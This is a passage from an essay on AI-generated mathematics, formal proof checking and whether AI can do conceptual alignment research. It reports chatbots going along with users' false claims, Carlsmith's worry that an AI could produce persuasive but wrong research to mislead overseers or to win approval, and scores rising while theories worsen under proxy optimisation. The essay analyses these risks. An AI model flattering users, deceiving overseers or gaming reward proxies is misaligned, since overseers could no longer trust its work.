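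A Chinese team then spent seven months of 2026 checking four of the theorems that lead towards it, with AI doing much of the work. One of the four had once taken 15 people six years to check. In early September, Han's *AI writes nearly a million lines of code* (2026) reported that the team still thought the full classification was a very long way off. Less than two months later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company had finished it. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

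Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues bypassed in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and the classification survived. This fits a pattern Gwern describes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, that flawed proofs more often have true conclusions than false ones. Gwern takes this as support for the view that proofs mainly guide other mathematicians towards conviction and insight. A proof that no mathematician has read doesn't provide that guidance.

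### Tao's digestion of a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to a point in the same space. Some of these maps are locally reversible, meaning that around every point there is a small region in which no two points go to the same place. The conjecture was that any such map is reversible over the whole space.

In July 2026 Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which came from work with the AI model Claude Fable. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed there. A reader can confirm this by substituting the numbers. Another short calculation shows that the map is locally reversible, because its Jacobian determinant, which has to be a nonzero constant, is −2. Fortune (2026) reported that others had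 verified the result by the next morning. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in a second proof checker, Isabelle.

None of this explained why such a map exists. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18 with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, yet all of them are zero, even though the map's three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients to adjust. The mathematician Terence Tao called this a "massive miracle" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which gives the first number as 1,299, a small slip. Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to rely on as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

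Tao's version starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic:

1. Different pairs can have the same product. For example, (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) is *x* − 1 times a quadratic, but it is also *x* − 2 times one and *x* − 3 times one. So multiplication is not reversible everywhere.
2. It is reversible locally if the two factors have no root in common and one fixes how to scale them. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor.
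3. These pairs form a space with one dimension too many, and it is not equivalent to ordinary space. Tao therefore kept only the pairs whose product satisfies one extra linear equation. There are essentially three kinds of equation to choose from, and with one of them the remaining pairs match the points of ordinary three-dimensional space exactly.

The first two steps are easy to believe once someone has pointed them out. Tao could confirm the third by calculation but did not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He replaced more than a thousand coincidences with one or two, and his construction suggests what to try next, such as polynomials of other degrees. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains only which terms appear in the map. It leaves the coefficients as an open problem, though Tao's construction produces those too.

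Most of the new proofs are much longer than this, and people have barely begun to digest them. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 so far. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, described the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. With that help, she got a clear statement of two key claims that were scattered over many pages. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations, so AI may also make proofs easier to digest.

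How much it matters whether people understand a proof depends on the theorem. If a computer certifies that no machine can meet some list of requirements, people who understand the requirements can stop trying to build one, even if they haven't followed the proof. But an explanation of why a puzzle seemed puzzling is no use until somebody understands it.

Sometimes a paper's lasting contribution is its definitions. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls an unpublished paper whose real innovation was two definitions rather than the theorem they led to. Other mathematicians later used them in a 700-page book. AI systems can now do some of this reuse. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that he had found one of his favourite constructions in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". AI systems might therefore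 find new uses for a good formalism within months instead of decades. But four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and these citations are little evidence of how useful anyone else will find it, because an AI system that cites its own earlier results is not an independent user.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, but not that the formal statement means what people think it means. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with complete Lean certificates, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A mismatch was unlikely for the result on the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition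 already in Lean's standard library.

Writing such statements takes work even when the proofs are skipped. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, with an axiom that lets the user skip every proof. The project still had to define the groups in the classification, including 26 that belong to no infinite family. Left to Solve, a website where people set AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems, of which only 1,939 (about 3%) have a statement in Lean.

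Mathematicians can usually close this gap, because they agree on what the Riemann hypothesis is. Alignment researchers also have to determine whether the definition fits the concept. Suppose someone calls an agent "safe" if its actions never raise anyone's risk of harm above what it would be if the agent did nothing. A machine that does nothing meets this definition, but probably no other machine does, since even booking a taxi slightly raises somebody's risk of a road accident. One could still prove that safe agents never deceive people, never resist shutdown and stay safe in groups of any size. These theorems would be correct, but they would probably apply only to machines that do nothing.

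The obvious fix is to add that a safe agent must book a taxi when asked. If every booking carries some risk, no machine meets the new definition. Any statement about *all* safe agents, even an absurd one, is then true because no such agents exist, and a proof checker would accept a proof of it. The student in the Princeton story made much the same mistake with functions that turned out to be constant.

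AI makes mistakes like this easier to catch. Anyone can now ask a model for the simplest machine that meets a definition, or for a proof that none does. They can also ask whether two rival definitions are equivalent. A proof of equivalence is one of the few kinds of theorem that count as evidence for a definition. So the number of theorems about a formalism is weaker evidence than it used to be, but an equivalence or a useful limit is as strong as before, and people have less excuse for not looking for one.

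### Theories that people write with chatbots

Chatbots also help people invent definitions. In 2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, a forum that publishes much of the theoretical work on alignment, wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a language model. Many of these posts were about whether the chatbot had become conscious, but others proposed theories of alignment. The forum's March 2025 policy allows AI assistance if the author adds significant value and vouches for everything in the post.

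In a July 2025 forum post for people who believe they have awoken ChatGPT, Justis Mills advised them to write their idea down without any AI help, cut it to a few sentences and show it to other humans. In September 2025, forum user eggsyntax suggested asking a different model for a critical analysis of the work in a fresh conversation, then stating a hypothesis that could turn out to be false and testing it.

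A fresh conversation helps because chatbots tend to go along with their users. In October 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues published a test that asked models to prove competition problems altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, and a proof checker would reject any such proof anyway. But it would accept a correct theorem about a machine that does nothing, so Mills's advice to explain the idea briefly to other people is probably the more useful check for a new definition.

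There is little data on how these theories fare. Moderators reject many posts for their writing, so we can't tell from the number of rejections how many of the ideas were wrong. Academic publishing is a rough comparison. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) describes a massive increase in submissions and a significant fall in their quality, now that AI has made papers easy to produce.

The proof about natural latents went much better than this, because the conjecture was exact and a computer could check the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a new theory of agency has neither safeguard. Even people with the right training may not know where to start. In the LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter asked Demski, Garrabrant, Wentworth and others to describe the state of the field.

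### Whether AI systems can do the conceptual work

Several AI companies hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems. In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined whether this could be done safely. He separated empirical research, which people can evaluate with experiments, from conceptual research, such as deciding which arguments about future AI are sound. He thought conceptual research would be much harder to evaluate, because neither experiments nor formal proofs settle most of it, and experts already disagree about the quality of human conceptual work. An AI system could therefore write something persuasive and wrong without anyone noticing, whether it was trying to mislead people or had just learned what they approve of.

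Carlsmith was still fairly hopeful. He suggested automating empirical research and using the results to make AI systems more trustworthy before relying on them for conceptual work. People could also examine both a system's conclusions and how it reached them.

In 2022 Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave another reason for optimism, that judging research is generally easier than producing it. This is now clearly true for proofs. Alpöge needed about 41 days for the Riemann hypothesis, and the people who maintain Lean certified the 17 million lines the next day, according to Hutchison. The history of definitions is more mixed. Gödel rejected Church's account of calculability but found Turing's convincing, so an expert can recognise the right analysis when it appears. But economists took decades to see what Nash's definition was useful for.

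Experiments on this question are scarce, and they mostly measure something related instead. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some had answers that no decision theorist would dispute, and others asked for a view on disputed points. Models that did better on the first kind also tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. That might be because the theory is right or because of something in the models' training, and this test can't distinguish between those explanations.

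Human graders are not very consistent either. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Most of those papers had experiments to judge, so agreement about purely conceptual work is unlikely to be better. Reviewers' scores are therefore a rough proxy for good research. If an AI theorist were trained on them, enough optimisation could make its theories worse while their scores kept rising, as with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.
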